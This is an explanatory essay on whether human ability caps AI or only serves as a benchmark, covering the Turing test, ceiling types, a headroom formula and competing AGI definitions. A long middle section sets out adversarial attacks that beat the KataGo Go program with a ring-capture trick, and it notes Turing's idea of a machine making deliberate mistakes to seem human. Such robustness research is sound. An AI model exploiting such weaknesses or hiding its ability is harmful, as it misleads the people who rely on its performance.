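# Human Ability as a Ceiling and a Benchmark for AI

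## What would it mean for human ability to be a ceiling for AI?

Artificial intelligence (AI) has no natural unit of measurement, so people usually measure it against human ability. Developers test new systems on bar exams or on scans that radiologists read, and forecasters try to predict when AI will reach "human level". Some writers also treat human ability as a limit that AI will approach but not pass. This idea of a human ceiling covers at least four separate claims, and evidence for one may have no bearing on the others.

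Human level means performance within the range that people reach on a stated task, and superhuman means better than the best unaided people on that task. A human baseline is the measured score of a particular group of people on a test. The first two terms need a stated task because a system can be superhuman at one thing and useless for nearly everything else, as a pocket calculator is with long division. Without a stated task, "human level" suggests a single line that runs from simple programs through people to something greater. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a 2026 philosophy paper, argues against this picture because AI is likely to combine superhuman capacities in some domains with subhuman performance in others. Animals do not fall on a single line either. The technology writer Kevin Kelly points out in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium, 2017) that a squirrel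 can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns.

### Benchmarks, thresholds and ceilings

A benchmark is a point of comparison, a threshold is a level at which consequences change, and a ceiling is a level that performance cannot or will not exceed. The horse was a benchmark for early engines, and manufacturers still quote horsepower, but nobody thinks horses limit how powerful engines can be. In *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier*, Ashby (1956) noted that machines had outdone human muscle for over a century and set out to show that they could outdo the brain as well.

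The best-known human benchmark for AI comes from the British mathematician Alan Turing, whose paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and has to decide which is which. Turing conceded that the game might be weighted too heavily against the machine. A man pretending to be a machine would give himself away at once by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic, and a machine might likewise do something that deserves to be called thinking but is "very different from what a man does". Turing called this objection a very strong one, but replied that it need not trouble us if a machine can play the game well anyway. On this view, passing the test is good evidence that a machine thinks, but failing it is only weak evidence that it doesn't.

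The game also cannot measure superhuman performance. Turing expected a well-programmed machine to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, because its accuracy would otherwise expose it. A machine gains nothing in the game by being better than a person, so the human level is the top of the scale. Although the test has this ceiling, Turing did not believe that machine ability did. Some critics appealed to results in mathematical logic which imply that, for any given machine, there are questions it cannot answer correctly. Turing replied that nobody had proved people to be free of such limits, and that a person who caught out one machine would not have triumphed over all of them. He wrote that there might be people cleverer than any given machine, and then other machines cleverer still.

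Turing forecast that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. Machines took longer than that to reach this threshold, but they have since well exceeded it. Researchers at the University of California San Diego found in March 2025 that interrogators took OpenAI's language model GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time. According to Johnson, that was much more often than they chose the actual people. Little changed on the day AI reached this famous benchmark, and Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* remarks that the achievement barely made the news.

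In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. Human ability is a threshold in this argument because it is roughly the level at which machines would take over from people as the source of further progress. The argument does not require a machine that surpasses every person at every intellectual activity, as the definition does. The process could begin before AI had overtaken people in everything, with a machine that was better than people at designing machines but still poor at judging character.

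An AI system need not exceed human ability to take over human work. A translation program that makes more mistakes than a professional may still take over much of the work if it costs almost nothing to run. Even the most ambitious early forecasts used the human mind as a marker without calling it a limit. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted in 1958 that the range of problems machines could handle would become "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (Roitblat, 2025) quotes this passage as an early definition of general intelligence. Simon and Newell's prediction concerns how many kinds of problem a machine can take on, and leaves open how well it might do at any of them.

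### Four claims and the evidence for them

The first claim is that human ability is a physical ceiling, meaning that no physical system could do better than people. In The Technium, Kelly asks what evidence we have that the limit of intelligence is not us, and "Why can't we be at the maximum?" He reasons that intelligence is presumably finite because every other physical quantity known to science is finite. This may well be right, but it gives no reason to place the limit at the human brain.

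AI Impacts (2022), a research project on the future of AI, knows of no reason to expect brains to be near the limit, and lists some reasons to expect the opposite. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a modern processor runs at about two billion cycles a second. Signals in the nervous system travel at up to hundreds of metres a second, while optical signals in a machine travel about a million times faster. A brain must also fit inside a skull and run on the energy that a body can spare. *Plenty of Room Above Us*, an online essay, concludes from similar constraints that the human level is an accident of evolution and not a natural plateau. These comparisons are good evidence that a machine could be faster and larger than a brain. They are weaker evidence that it could give better answers, since speed and size do not improve every kind of answer. AI Impacts also says that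 it has not seen a careful accounting of how much room there is above the human level.

A machine that beats the best people at a task refutes a physical ceiling for that task, and chess and Go programs did this years ago. Anyone who still defends a physical ceiling must therefore defend a narrower one. François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of machine intelligence, did so in March 2026, in posts that the economist Noah Smith quotes on his blog Noahpinion. Chollet described intelligence as a conversion ratio, roughly how much skill a learner gets out of its experience. He compared raising it to making a ball rounder, where further work changes little once the ball is nearly a perfect sphere. He thinks smart people are not quite at the bound, and that they can mostly get the other advantages of machines, such as speed and perfect recall, through tools.

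Towell, in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, objects that any such optimum is relative to a class of problems. Human minds may be close to optimal for the problems our ancestors faced but far from optimal for others. He also doubts that tools close the gap. A notebook can store five hundred variables, but its owner can still think about the relations among only a few of them at once. His example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a problem that people with computers had worked on for decades. The objection seems sound, though limited. Supporting Chollet's claim would require measuring how much people learn from given data and comparing that with the most any learner could, for more than one class of problem.

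The second claim is that research will run into a progress ceiling, meaning that AI will stop improving, or improve much more slowly, once it reaches human level, even though physics and the task would allow more. *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that AI will meet bottlenecks and plateaus but argues that these don't imply a limit close to the human range. A defender of the progress ceiling therefore has to explain why the limit would be there and not much lower or much higher.

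Ordinary engineering provides at least one possible explanation for such a ceiling. In *Machine Learning Yearning*, a handbook for developers, Ng (2018) gives three reasons why it is easier to build a system for a task that people do well. People can supply correct answers for the system to learn from, they can see why it went wrong in a particular case, and their own error rate is a target that developers know to be achievable. All three aids weaken as the system surpasses people, and Ng reports that progress is usually slower from then on. Progress can still continue, though, and the aids remain useful wherever people get cases right that the system gets wrong. A test of this claim would need scores over time on tasks where people fall well short of the highest score that any system could reach with the information available. Where people are already close to that limit, scores would have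 to level off near human level anyway, so a flattening curve would not be evidence for the claim.

The third claim is that the task itself allows nothing better than human performance. This is easy to establish in a small closed game. People can play tic-tac-toe perfectly, as AI Impacts notes, so no machine will play it better. Unlike a physical ceiling, a task ceiling would bind even a machine of unlimited power. A physical ceiling can also exist without a task ceiling. A well-designed code has a solution, but possibly no computer that fits in the universe could find it.

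Outside games, the usual reason for a task ceiling is irreducible error, which remains however good the method because the outcome is partly random given the available information. Statisticians call the lowest achievable error rate the Bayes error. Human performance can only set an upper bound on it. Ng gives the example of diagnosis from x-ray images, in which the error rate is 15 per cent for a person with a little training, 10 per cent for a junior doctor, 5 per cent for an experienced doctor, and 2 per cent for a small team of doctors in discussion. The team's result shows that the Bayes error is at most 2 per cent, but it could be lower. Someone who had tested only junior doctors might have mistaken 10 per cent for the limit of the task.

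Human scores alone can never show that a task ceiling exists. That takes a proof, as in a solved game, or a study of the task's randomness, such as checking how often cases that look identical beforehand turn out differently. In a passage that Noahpinion quotes, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they think irreducible error is high in many important areas and people are already close to this kind of ceiling. A task ceiling also depends on the information available. A better scanner may raise the best possible performance in diagnosis even if whoever reads the images is no more intelligent.

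The fourth claim, a value ceiling, is that better performance is possible but worth little. AI Impacts gives the examples of choosing lunch from a menu and making a booking, where a person already gets most of the available value, so a better choice could add hardly anything. AI Impacts adds that a machine could still do these tasks much faster or more cheaply. A value ceiling on the quality of the result therefore still allows large gains in speed or cost, and anyone who asserts one should state which kind of value they mean.

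Kelly has a different reason to expect low returns. In The Technium, he uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He argues that no amount of thought about the existing literature will reveal how cells age, because the necessary data won't exist until someone runs the experiments. In Noahpinion, Smith takes the possibility of diminishing returns seriously but doubts that it would limit AI's effects much. Owners can run more copies of a machine by building more computers. A machine can also absorb the many small tricks scattered among a factory's workers, and it may find regularities too diffuse for any person to grasp or explain.

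To test for a value ceiling, we need to know whether outcomes, such as patients cured or goods produced, improve after performance on the task does. Such evidence is hard to interpret. Smith observes that the economy has changed little although AI now outperforms people at a good deal of mathematics and programming. This could be because extra intelligence is worth little, or because institutions are slow to use it, an explanation Smith attributes to the writer Ruxandra Teslo. Economy-wide figures will not distinguish between the two. A fairer test would look at places where people act on AI's better answers without delay.

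### Measuring headroom

A task ceiling is rarely all or nothing, so it helps to have a number for how much room people leave. Headroom is the share of the distance from chance to the best possible performance that people have not yet covered:

headroom = (best possible − human) / (best possible − chance)

A headroom of 0 means that people already do as well as any system could, and a headroom of 1 means that they do no better than guessing. On a multiple-choice test with four options per question, guessing averages 25 per cent. If people score 85 per cent and a perfect score is 100, headroom is (100 − 85) / (100 − 25) = 15/75 = 0.20.

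Now suppose that the answer key is wrong for 5 questions in every 100. A system that always gave the true answer would score 95, so the true maximum is 95, and headroom falls to (95 − 85) / (95 − 25), which is 10/70, or 0.14. A third of the points that people seemed to lose could not have been earned with correct answers. A system that scored 98 on this test would have reproduced some of the mistakes in the key, perhaps because the key was in its training data. Faulty answers are common enough that Ng, in a letter to students titled *AI Versus Human-Level Performance, Part 2*, advises developers to suspect the labels when people wrote them and other people score well below 100 per cent against them.

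Often nobody knows the best possible score, but the highest score that anyone or anything has fairly achieved can be used in its place to give a minimum for headroom. This works because headroom rises with the best possible score, provided that people do better than chance. If the best system so far scores 92 on the test above, headroom is at least (92 − 85) / (92 − 25), or about 0.10, and a better system would raise that minimum. Headroom also depends on which people are chosen. In Ng's x-ray example, if a perfect score is possible, headroom is seven and a half times as large for the barely trained person as for the team of doctors.

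The formula needs a scale with a maximum, so it does not apply to speed, cost or chess ratings. It also does not measure how much the remaining headroom is worth. The team of doctors leaves very little headroom, but a system that halved their error rate would prevent one wrong diagnosis in every hundred images.

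## Must AI think as people do to outperform them?

Headroom compares scores, regardless of how they were achieved. A machine can outperform people at a task while lacking some of the abilities that people use for it. Many discussions of AI assume instead that a machine will outperform people only once it has reproduced general cognition, the human capacity to learn and carry out a wide range of unrelated tasks. But what happens in the world depends on how well someone or something performs a task, and a different set of abilities may give an equal or better result.

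When chess programs first overtook the world's best players, those players were probably still better at judging which positions were promising. The programs won because they could search enough extra continuations to make up for their poorer judgement. Something similar could happen in less structured work. A scientist with a small laboratory needs good judgement about which experiments to run, but a system that could run every promising experiment and sort through the results might not. This would only work where experiments are cheap and quick.

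The first step of the argument has exceptions, since people sometimes care who does something. Someone who hopes for a letter from a friend doesn't want a better letter from a machine. Where people only want the result, the argument seems sound, but it doesn't establish which human abilities a machine doesn't need. People can easily guess wrong about that, even for a board game.

### The gap in superhuman Go programs

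In Go, two players place black and white stones on a grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it, so judging which groups are safe is a basic skill. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2022) found that KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, had a serious gap in this skill even though it could beat the best human players.

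The researchers found the weakness by training a second program, an adversary, solely to beat KataGo. KataGo had learned by playing against itself, whereas the adversary learned by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo, which it could query to predict the copy's replies. The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo when KataGo chose its moves without looking ahead. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The team then added a rule that barred KataGo from passing while doing so could still change the result, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

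The team trained another adversary against this protected version, using about 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo, and it found a deeper weakness. The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of such a game, often until one move before the capture. Giving KataGo more computing time per move helps only somewhat. Programmers measure this in "visits", roughly the number of positions the program examines before a move. At 4,096 visits, where KataGo was already much stronger than the best human players, the adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games. At ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, it still won 72 per cent of 50 games.

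The adversary is a poor Go player that loses to amateurs, but its trick is simple enough for people to use. A Go expert on the research team learned it from the game records and, without computer help, won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional almost certain to beat anyone.

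KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of the program's training games from positions in which the ring trick was already under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning. After further training, it won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits against the improved KataGo. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences, and newly trained adversaries beat all of them:

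- KataGo's own defence, after a year of training on ring positions, still lost 65 per cent of games at 4,096 visits. According to *Beyond the Board*, an account of the work by the research group FAR.AI, the figure fell to 27 per cent at 65,536 visits. A stronger KataGo from May 2024 lost 56 per cent at that higher setting to another new adversary.
- Nine alternating rounds of attack and defence produced a version that beat all the earlier adversaries but lost 42 per cent of games to the last one at 65,536 visits.
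- A program built on a different type of neural network, in case the usual type was to blame, lost 78 per cent at 65,536 visits.

Most of the successful attacks still used rings. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer confirms this for the attack on the new type of network. The rings differ in size, position and what lies inside them, but people find them all about equally easy to handle. The defended programs handled the variants they had trained on but failed against new ones, so they had apparently not learned the general idea that amateurs pick up quickly. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because an opponent that shares a program's habits gives it little reason to explore such positions.

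KataGo became stronger than any human player in ordinary games without an ability that seems necessary for playing well, which supports the argument that AI can surpass people without replicating them. The gap seems not to have hurt KataGo's results for years. Professionals and enthusiasts had used the program since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before them. But an unaided person who knew the trick could beat KataGo most of the time. Whether KataGo was superhuman therefore depends on whether the stated task is to beat strong players who play normally or to beat anyone at all.

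### Odd failures and isolated high scores

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that we should expect such gaps. They describe an intelligence as more familiar or more strange depending on how much it thinks as we do. They build on the work of another philosopher, Susan Schneider, who calls AI with such uneven abilities "savant systems."

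Schneider criticizes a common picture of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a disputed term that usually means AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. In this picture, AI first becomes as able as a normal person, in much the same way, and only later becomes superintelligent. But today's chatbots already far exceed people in some respects, so developers would have to make them worse at those things to produce a machine with an ordinary human profile. Anyone waiting for such a machine as a sign that something greater is coming may never see it.

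People often cite AI's strange failures as evidence against its abilities. In one well-known case, researchers alter a picture so slightly that people notice no difference, but an image classifier, a program that labels pictures, mislabels it as something absurd. Some critics conclude that the classifier never learned what the object was. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply with 2019 experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, which indicate that classifiers respond consistently to real features of the picture that people cannot see. They also point out that people fall for optical illusions, and that nobody takes this as proof that people lack general intelligence.

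Inferring low overall ability from one ridiculous mistake assumes that abilities rise and fall together. That assumption is a rough guide for people, since we would doubt the mathematics of an adult who could not count. We have much less reason to make it about a machine with a different structure and history. The same caution applies to high scores. In people, skill at the puzzles in an IQ test may go along with wider abilities. Language models score above the human average on such tests, but this doesn't show that they have those wider abilities.

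This defence of AI could easily go too far. If we can dismiss every failure as strange, no result could ever count against a system's ability. Chilson and Schwitzgebel avoid this by claiming only that such errors do not disprove general intelligence "on their own". Many failures across unrelated tasks would still be evidence of narrow ability, and a single failure may be all that matters to someone who depends on that task. The ring trick doesn't show that KataGo is bad at Go, but it is a good reason not to rely on KataGo to beat an opponent who might know the trick.

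### Are people general?

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues (2026) go further and deny that people have general intelligence. In their view, evolution made people specialists in surviving in the physical world. Walking across a cluttered room seems easier to us than playing chess, although chess is much easier to program. We call ourselves general because we judge generality by the tasks we can do and don't notice the ones we can't.

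Goldfeder and colleagues use Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player in history, as their main example. Carlsen shows how far people can adapt to chess, but he plays far worse than programs that are not especially hard to write. From this they conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards and that people in general are bad at it.

LeCun had already called the idea of general intelligence "complete BS" on a podcast. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered that LeCun was "just plain incorrect", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Others made a more modest objection, reported in Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025), that people can be generalists without being the best at everything, especially compared with a machine like a calculator. This seems right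 as far as it goes. Generality is a matter of degree, and few would deny that Carlsen can do many more things than a chess program.

Hassabis made a stronger claim, and Elon Musk backed him. Hassabis accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to act intelligently in every environment that a computer could describe. He argued that brains are general in the same sense as a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any computation. On this view, a brain could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt this, but argue that it would change little if it were true, because real people have finite memory, time and attention, and within those limits they can handle only a tiny part of the problems that exist.

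*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, an online essay about making advanced AI safe, defends the universality of human thought in more detail. It argues that people can imagine and model any mathematical object, and that they cope with complexity by grouping details into larger units, as when they treat a long series of chess moves as a strategy or a mass of traders as a market. When a system is too complicated to hold in mind, they can often work on it with pen and paper. People would then be limited only in how much they can handle, and could work on any kind of problem.

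Even if this is correct, it tells us little about who will perform better. A person with enough paper could in principle work through a chess program by hand and play exactly as well as the program does. But at one cycle per second, without sleep, this person would need over sixty years to do what a two-billion-cycle-per-second processor does in one second, so Carlsen would still lose every timed game. An ordinary laptop is also universal in this sense, apart from its limited memory, and the essay acknowledges that it doesn't take much to make a system universal. Performance depends on such limits, so Hassabis may be right about what brains could do without them, and Goldfeder and colleagues may also be right about what people do with them.

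The essay also claims that general intelligence is all or nothing, that any generally capable agent must have it in the same sense as people do, and that a machine without it would lack "truly transformative capabilities". If true, this would be a stronger objection to the argument that AI can surpass people without replicating them, because machines could beat us at chess and still be unable to replace human scientists until they had general cognition. The essay supports the claim with two analogies: a system either can or cannot run every computation, and there is arguably only one correct way to reason with probabilities. These analogies show that a sharp threshold is possible, but not that intelligence has one. A machine that had crossed such a threshold could also still lack many human abilities, such as intuition about chess positions or skill at recognizing faces.

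Goldfeder and colleagues propose a different goal for AI research, which they call Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. A system with this intelligence can adapt to exceed people at any task people can do, and to perform useful tasks that people cannot do. They would measure progress by how quickly a system learns new tasks. They see human baselines as useful early in development, but not as a guide to superhuman performance, which they think machines can reach without imitating people.

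They expect specialised systems to outperform people first, because a system with limited resources does better if it concentrates them on fewer tasks. Their example is AlphaFold, a program built solely to work on proteins. They also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method is best for every possible problem. The theorem supports them less than it seems to, because it covers all possible problems, including endless ones with no pattern, while the actual world is full of regularities that a broad learner can use repeatedly. The case for specialists is also hard to test. They accept that a broad system could match a specialist by specialising internally, so even a general model that equalled AlphaFold would count as support for their theory.

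The proposal is closer to AGI than it sounds, because a system that could learn to exceed people at anything they can do would also satisfy many definitions of AGI. The proposal adds an emphasis on learning speed and the freedom to ignore human abilities that serve no useful purpose. The paper leaves open how to decide which tasks are useful.

Hassabis's own definition of AGI requires AI to be much more like people. *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (Marcus, 2026) transcribes a January 2026 interview in which Hassabis defined AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities that people have, "and I mean all". These include devising a theory like general relativity and founding a new genre of art, and he would add the physical skill of an athlete. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of current AI, shares the definition. It is a coherent research goal but a poor way to tell when AI will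 begin to outperform people at work that matters, since AlphaFold outperformed people at predicting protein shapes while falling far short of the definition.

### When one missing ability stops the whole job

Most of these examples involve a single well-defined task. Jobs usually consist of many linked steps, and here a missing human ability can be much more costly. Goldfeder and colleagues touch on the problem when they criticise language models, which produce text one piece at a time. They cite a formula from a lecture by LeCun. If each piece has a probability e of going wrong, and a mistake can never be put right, the probability that n pieces are all correct is:

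P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

The same reasoning applies to a job in which every step is necessary. Suppose a machine does each of ten steps correctly 99 per cent of the time. It will complete the job about 90 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰). If it does one of the ten steps correctly only 20 per cent of the time, because that step needs an ability it lacks, its success rate falls to about 18 per cent (0.99⁹ × 0.20). Perfecting the other nine steps would raise this only to 20 per cent. A person who does every step correctly 95 per cent of the time completes the job about 60 per cent of the time, more than three times as often as the machine, despite being worse at nine of the ten steps.

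This is a serious objection to inferring success in a whole occupation from high scores on separate tasks. It doesn't refute the original argument, because the machine in the example does not outperform people at the job. The formula also assumes that failures at different steps are independent and that nobody notices or repairs a mistake. When these assumptions don't hold, a weak step may matter much less.

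One remedy for a weak step is to try it again. If someone can reliably check the result, and each new attempt has the same 20 per cent chance of success, at least one of ten attempts will succeed 89 per cent of the time. The whole job then succeeds about 82 per cent of the time. When each attempt costs little, a machine can make many more than a person could. Repetition is much less useful when the machine fails for the same reason each time. KataGo, for example, could examine ten million positions before a move and still lose most of its games to the ring trick.

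Another option is to let a person take over the weak step. If the person gets that step right 95 per cent of the time, the job succeeds about 87 per cent of the time, which is better than either the person or the machine could do alone. The person then limits the speed of the work. If the step used to take a tenth of the total time, the job can become at most ten times faster, however quickly the machine does the rest.

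People may also be able to redesign the job to remove the step that AI does badly. Cars could not cross rough ground the way horses could, so people built better roads. Wang and colleagues did something similar to stop KataGo from passing too early. They wrote a rule that made it unnecessary for the program to judge when to pass, and it lost almost none of its strength in normal play. Nobody had a comparably simple rule for the rings, because judging whether a group is safe is part of nearly every game.

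The objection is strongest where the step is unavoidable, nobody can check the result in time, and a failure cannot be undone. A negotiator who insults the other side cannot restart the meeting. The objection is also stronger when the machine has an opponent. Ring positions are so rare in ordinary Go that KataGo's weakness in them hardly affects its average results, but an opponent who knows about it can create them on purpose. Opponents in fraud, litigation and war will also look for whatever a machine does badly and make it do that as often as they can.

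## Which people and which abilities should AI be measured against?

Whether KataGo is superhuman depends on the stated task, and most claims about human level also depend on which people the speaker has in mind. OpenAI defines AGI as autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and Google describes it as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, point out that "humans" could mean the best person at each task, a person picked at random, an average over everyone, or humanity as a whole. The same system can be above human level on one reading and below it on another.

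### One score, several groups of people

GPQA Diamond is a set of very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Its creators call the questions "Google-proof" because non-specialists should struggle with them even when they can use a search engine. Each question has four options, so guessing averages 25 per cent. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) reports that specialists average about 70 per cent and leading models score 85 to 88.

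A system that scores 86 per cent is far ahead of someone with no scientific training, who could do little better than guess, and 16 points ahead of specialists, who average 70 per cent in their own field. If the three subjects had equal numbers of questions, a biologist who got 70 per cent in biology and guessed at the rest would score (70 + 25 + 25) / 3, or 40 per cent. The system would lead this biologist by 46 points, but would lead a team with one specialist for each subject by only 16.

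We also can't tell from the average how the system compares with the best specialists. If specialists' scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, about 5 per cent of them would beat a score of 86. If the standard deviation is 15 points, about 14 per cent would. Anyone who claims that AI has passed the best people therefore needs individual scores from a group large enough to include some of them.

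The right comparison group depends on the purpose of the comparison. A hospital considering AI to read scans should compare it with the doctors who read them now, even if better doctors exist elsewhere. Someone who worries that AI will help amateurs do dangerous chemistry needs to know what amateurs can do without it. A claim about a human ceiling requires a comparison with the best people, because a machine can beat an average person and still be well within the human range.

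A random sample of humanity sets a low bar, though it may sound like the fairest choice. The world's population includes babies and people with age-related cognitive decline, so Romero and colleagues acknowledge that AI may reach this "human level" more easily than the level of healthy, educated adults. At the other extreme, a composite of the best person at every task sets a bar that no individual has ever met.

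### Which abilities count

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) choose a standard between these extremes. They define AGI as AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult's. They take ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory and give each one a tenth of the total score. Psychologists developed the theory by giving people many different tests and working out which scores rise and fall together.

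| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Describe the role of Iran's Guardian Council | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a probability problem about dice | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that meets several constraints | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
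| Long-term memory storage | Recall the name of someone met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Count the people in a picture | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Work out 9 × 10 × 11 quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total (per cent)** | | **27** | **57** |

These totals describe models from 2023 and 2025, and newer models may score higher. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a score of 100 per cent represents someone who has mastered every tested area. Many people with degrees could not answer the sample questions on the Guardian Council or the molecular shape of sulfur tetrafluoride, so an ordinary well-educated adult would probably fall short of AGI on this test. Researchers would have to test such adults to learn by how much.

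Adding up the ten scores also lets strength in one area hide a complete failure in another. A system with full marks in nine abilities and none in long-term memory storage would score 90 per cent, although it could never learn anything lasting from its work. Hendrycks and colleagues use this example and recommend publishing the whole profile. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability across the board, and tries several ways of combining the scores. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, penalises gaps. A single zero makes the result zero, so GPT-5 drops from 57 per cent to zero. That seems too harsh for a system that many people find useful, but the sum seems too lenient for one meant to work without help for months.

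A harder question is whether workarounds should count. A language model can make up for its lack of lasting memory by rereading a long record of earlier work, and for unreliable recall by searching the internet. Hendrycks and colleagues call these "capability contortions" and give no credit for them, because they want to know whether the system has the underlying ability. This seems too strict for predicting what AI will be able to do, since a workaround that completes the task is as good as the ability it replaces. They also object that, in practice, rereading becomes computationally demanding and fails on tasks that build up weeks of material, but a test that lasted several weeks would reveal that failure anyway.

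By contrast, Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring what a system accomplishes, regardless of how, and testing it together with its built-in tools. It lists eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. Two further faculties, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

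Burnell and colleagues would give the same unpublished tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to the system and to a representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school. The system's score on each faculty would be the percentage of the sample it outperforms. They acknowledge that tools complicate this, because if a system can look up historical events online, a history quiz tests its ability to search rather than its memory. Giving people the same access makes the comparison fairer, but the quiz still doesn't test memory. So far they have published only profiles of imaginary systems.

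Their percentiles are also easy to misread. A system that beats the median person on all ten faculties would be a better all-rounder than most of the people in the sample, though it may sound like an average adult. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 (2¹⁰) would be above the median on all ten. Human abilities tend to go together, so the real share is larger, but still less than half. Burnell and colleagues describe a system that falls below the median on one or more faculties as having significant weaknesses. Most adults would also have significant weaknesses by that standard, and these don't prevent them from holding jobs.

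This framework builds on the *Levels of AGI* that Meredith Ringel Morris and others at Google DeepMind proposed in 2023. Their scheme rates a system's performance, in percentiles of human performance, separately from the range of tasks it covers. A chess program can therefore rank very high on performance without being general. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026), the scheme placed leading language models at its first level, "Emerging AGI". The next level, "Competent AGI", is closer to what most people had meant by the term, and no public system had reached it. Rating performance and range separately avoids placing all systems on a single line from simple programs to superhuman ones, but someone must still decide which tasks make up the range.

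### Counting paid work

Definitions based on paid work leave that decision to employers and customers. Fletcher and Khan describe an "Economic Turing Test" proposed by Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. An AI agent passes for a job if it does the work and an employer then hires it without knowing that it is AI. Mann would call AI transformative once it can pass for half of all jobs, weighted by money. If the weights are wages, ten jobs that pay £300,000 count as much as a hundred that pay £30,000, so AI could reach the threshold while still unable to pass for most workers' jobs. If AI lowers the wages for a kind of work, that work's weight will also shrink, so a fair count would need to use wages from a fixed date.

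The crudest measure of AGI is profit. Fletcher and Khan cite leaked documents in which OpenAI and Microsoft tied AGI to $100 billion in profits. Hendrycks and colleagues object that narrow technologies such as the iPhone also earn billions. They distinguish AGI from "Replacement AI", which does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. This distinction seems sensible. Money is a reasonable measure of AI's economic importance, but a product can earn a lot without being general, and law or custom can keep a very general system out of many jobs.

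To see how much the choice of definition matters, Aguilera Briones used several families of definitions to check the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only definitions based on task performance supported the claim. Definitions based on levels of capability, psychological tests or efficiency in learning did not, and those based on paid work could not settle the question without evidence that AI was replacing labour. He did all the scoring himself, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so others might score it differently and newer systems might change the result. But the disagreement is unlikely to disappear as AI improves, because the definitions measure different things. Aguilera Briones adds that a company may profit from a particular verdict. This is a good reason for someone else to decide whether a system has met the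 company's definition, even if the definition itself is sound.

### A scale based on how many people succeed

Romero and colleagues try to avoid choosing a single threshold. They ask what share of the world's population would answer a given question correctly, and use the answer to set its level of difficulty. If p is the share who would succeed, the level is

L = −log_B(p)

where B, the base, says how much rarer success becomes with each level. With a base of 10, one person in ten can answer a question at level 1, one in a hundred at level 2, and one in a thousand at level 3. A system that reliably answers level 3 questions is then doing something that one person in a thousand can do, whichever test the questions came from.

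They use 18 such scales, among them logical reasoning, spatial reasoning, attention and knowledge of the natural sciences. A language model follows a written guide to rate how much of each ability a question demands. The questions come from five collections with published human results, including international school tests and a reasoning test taken by British adults over 40.

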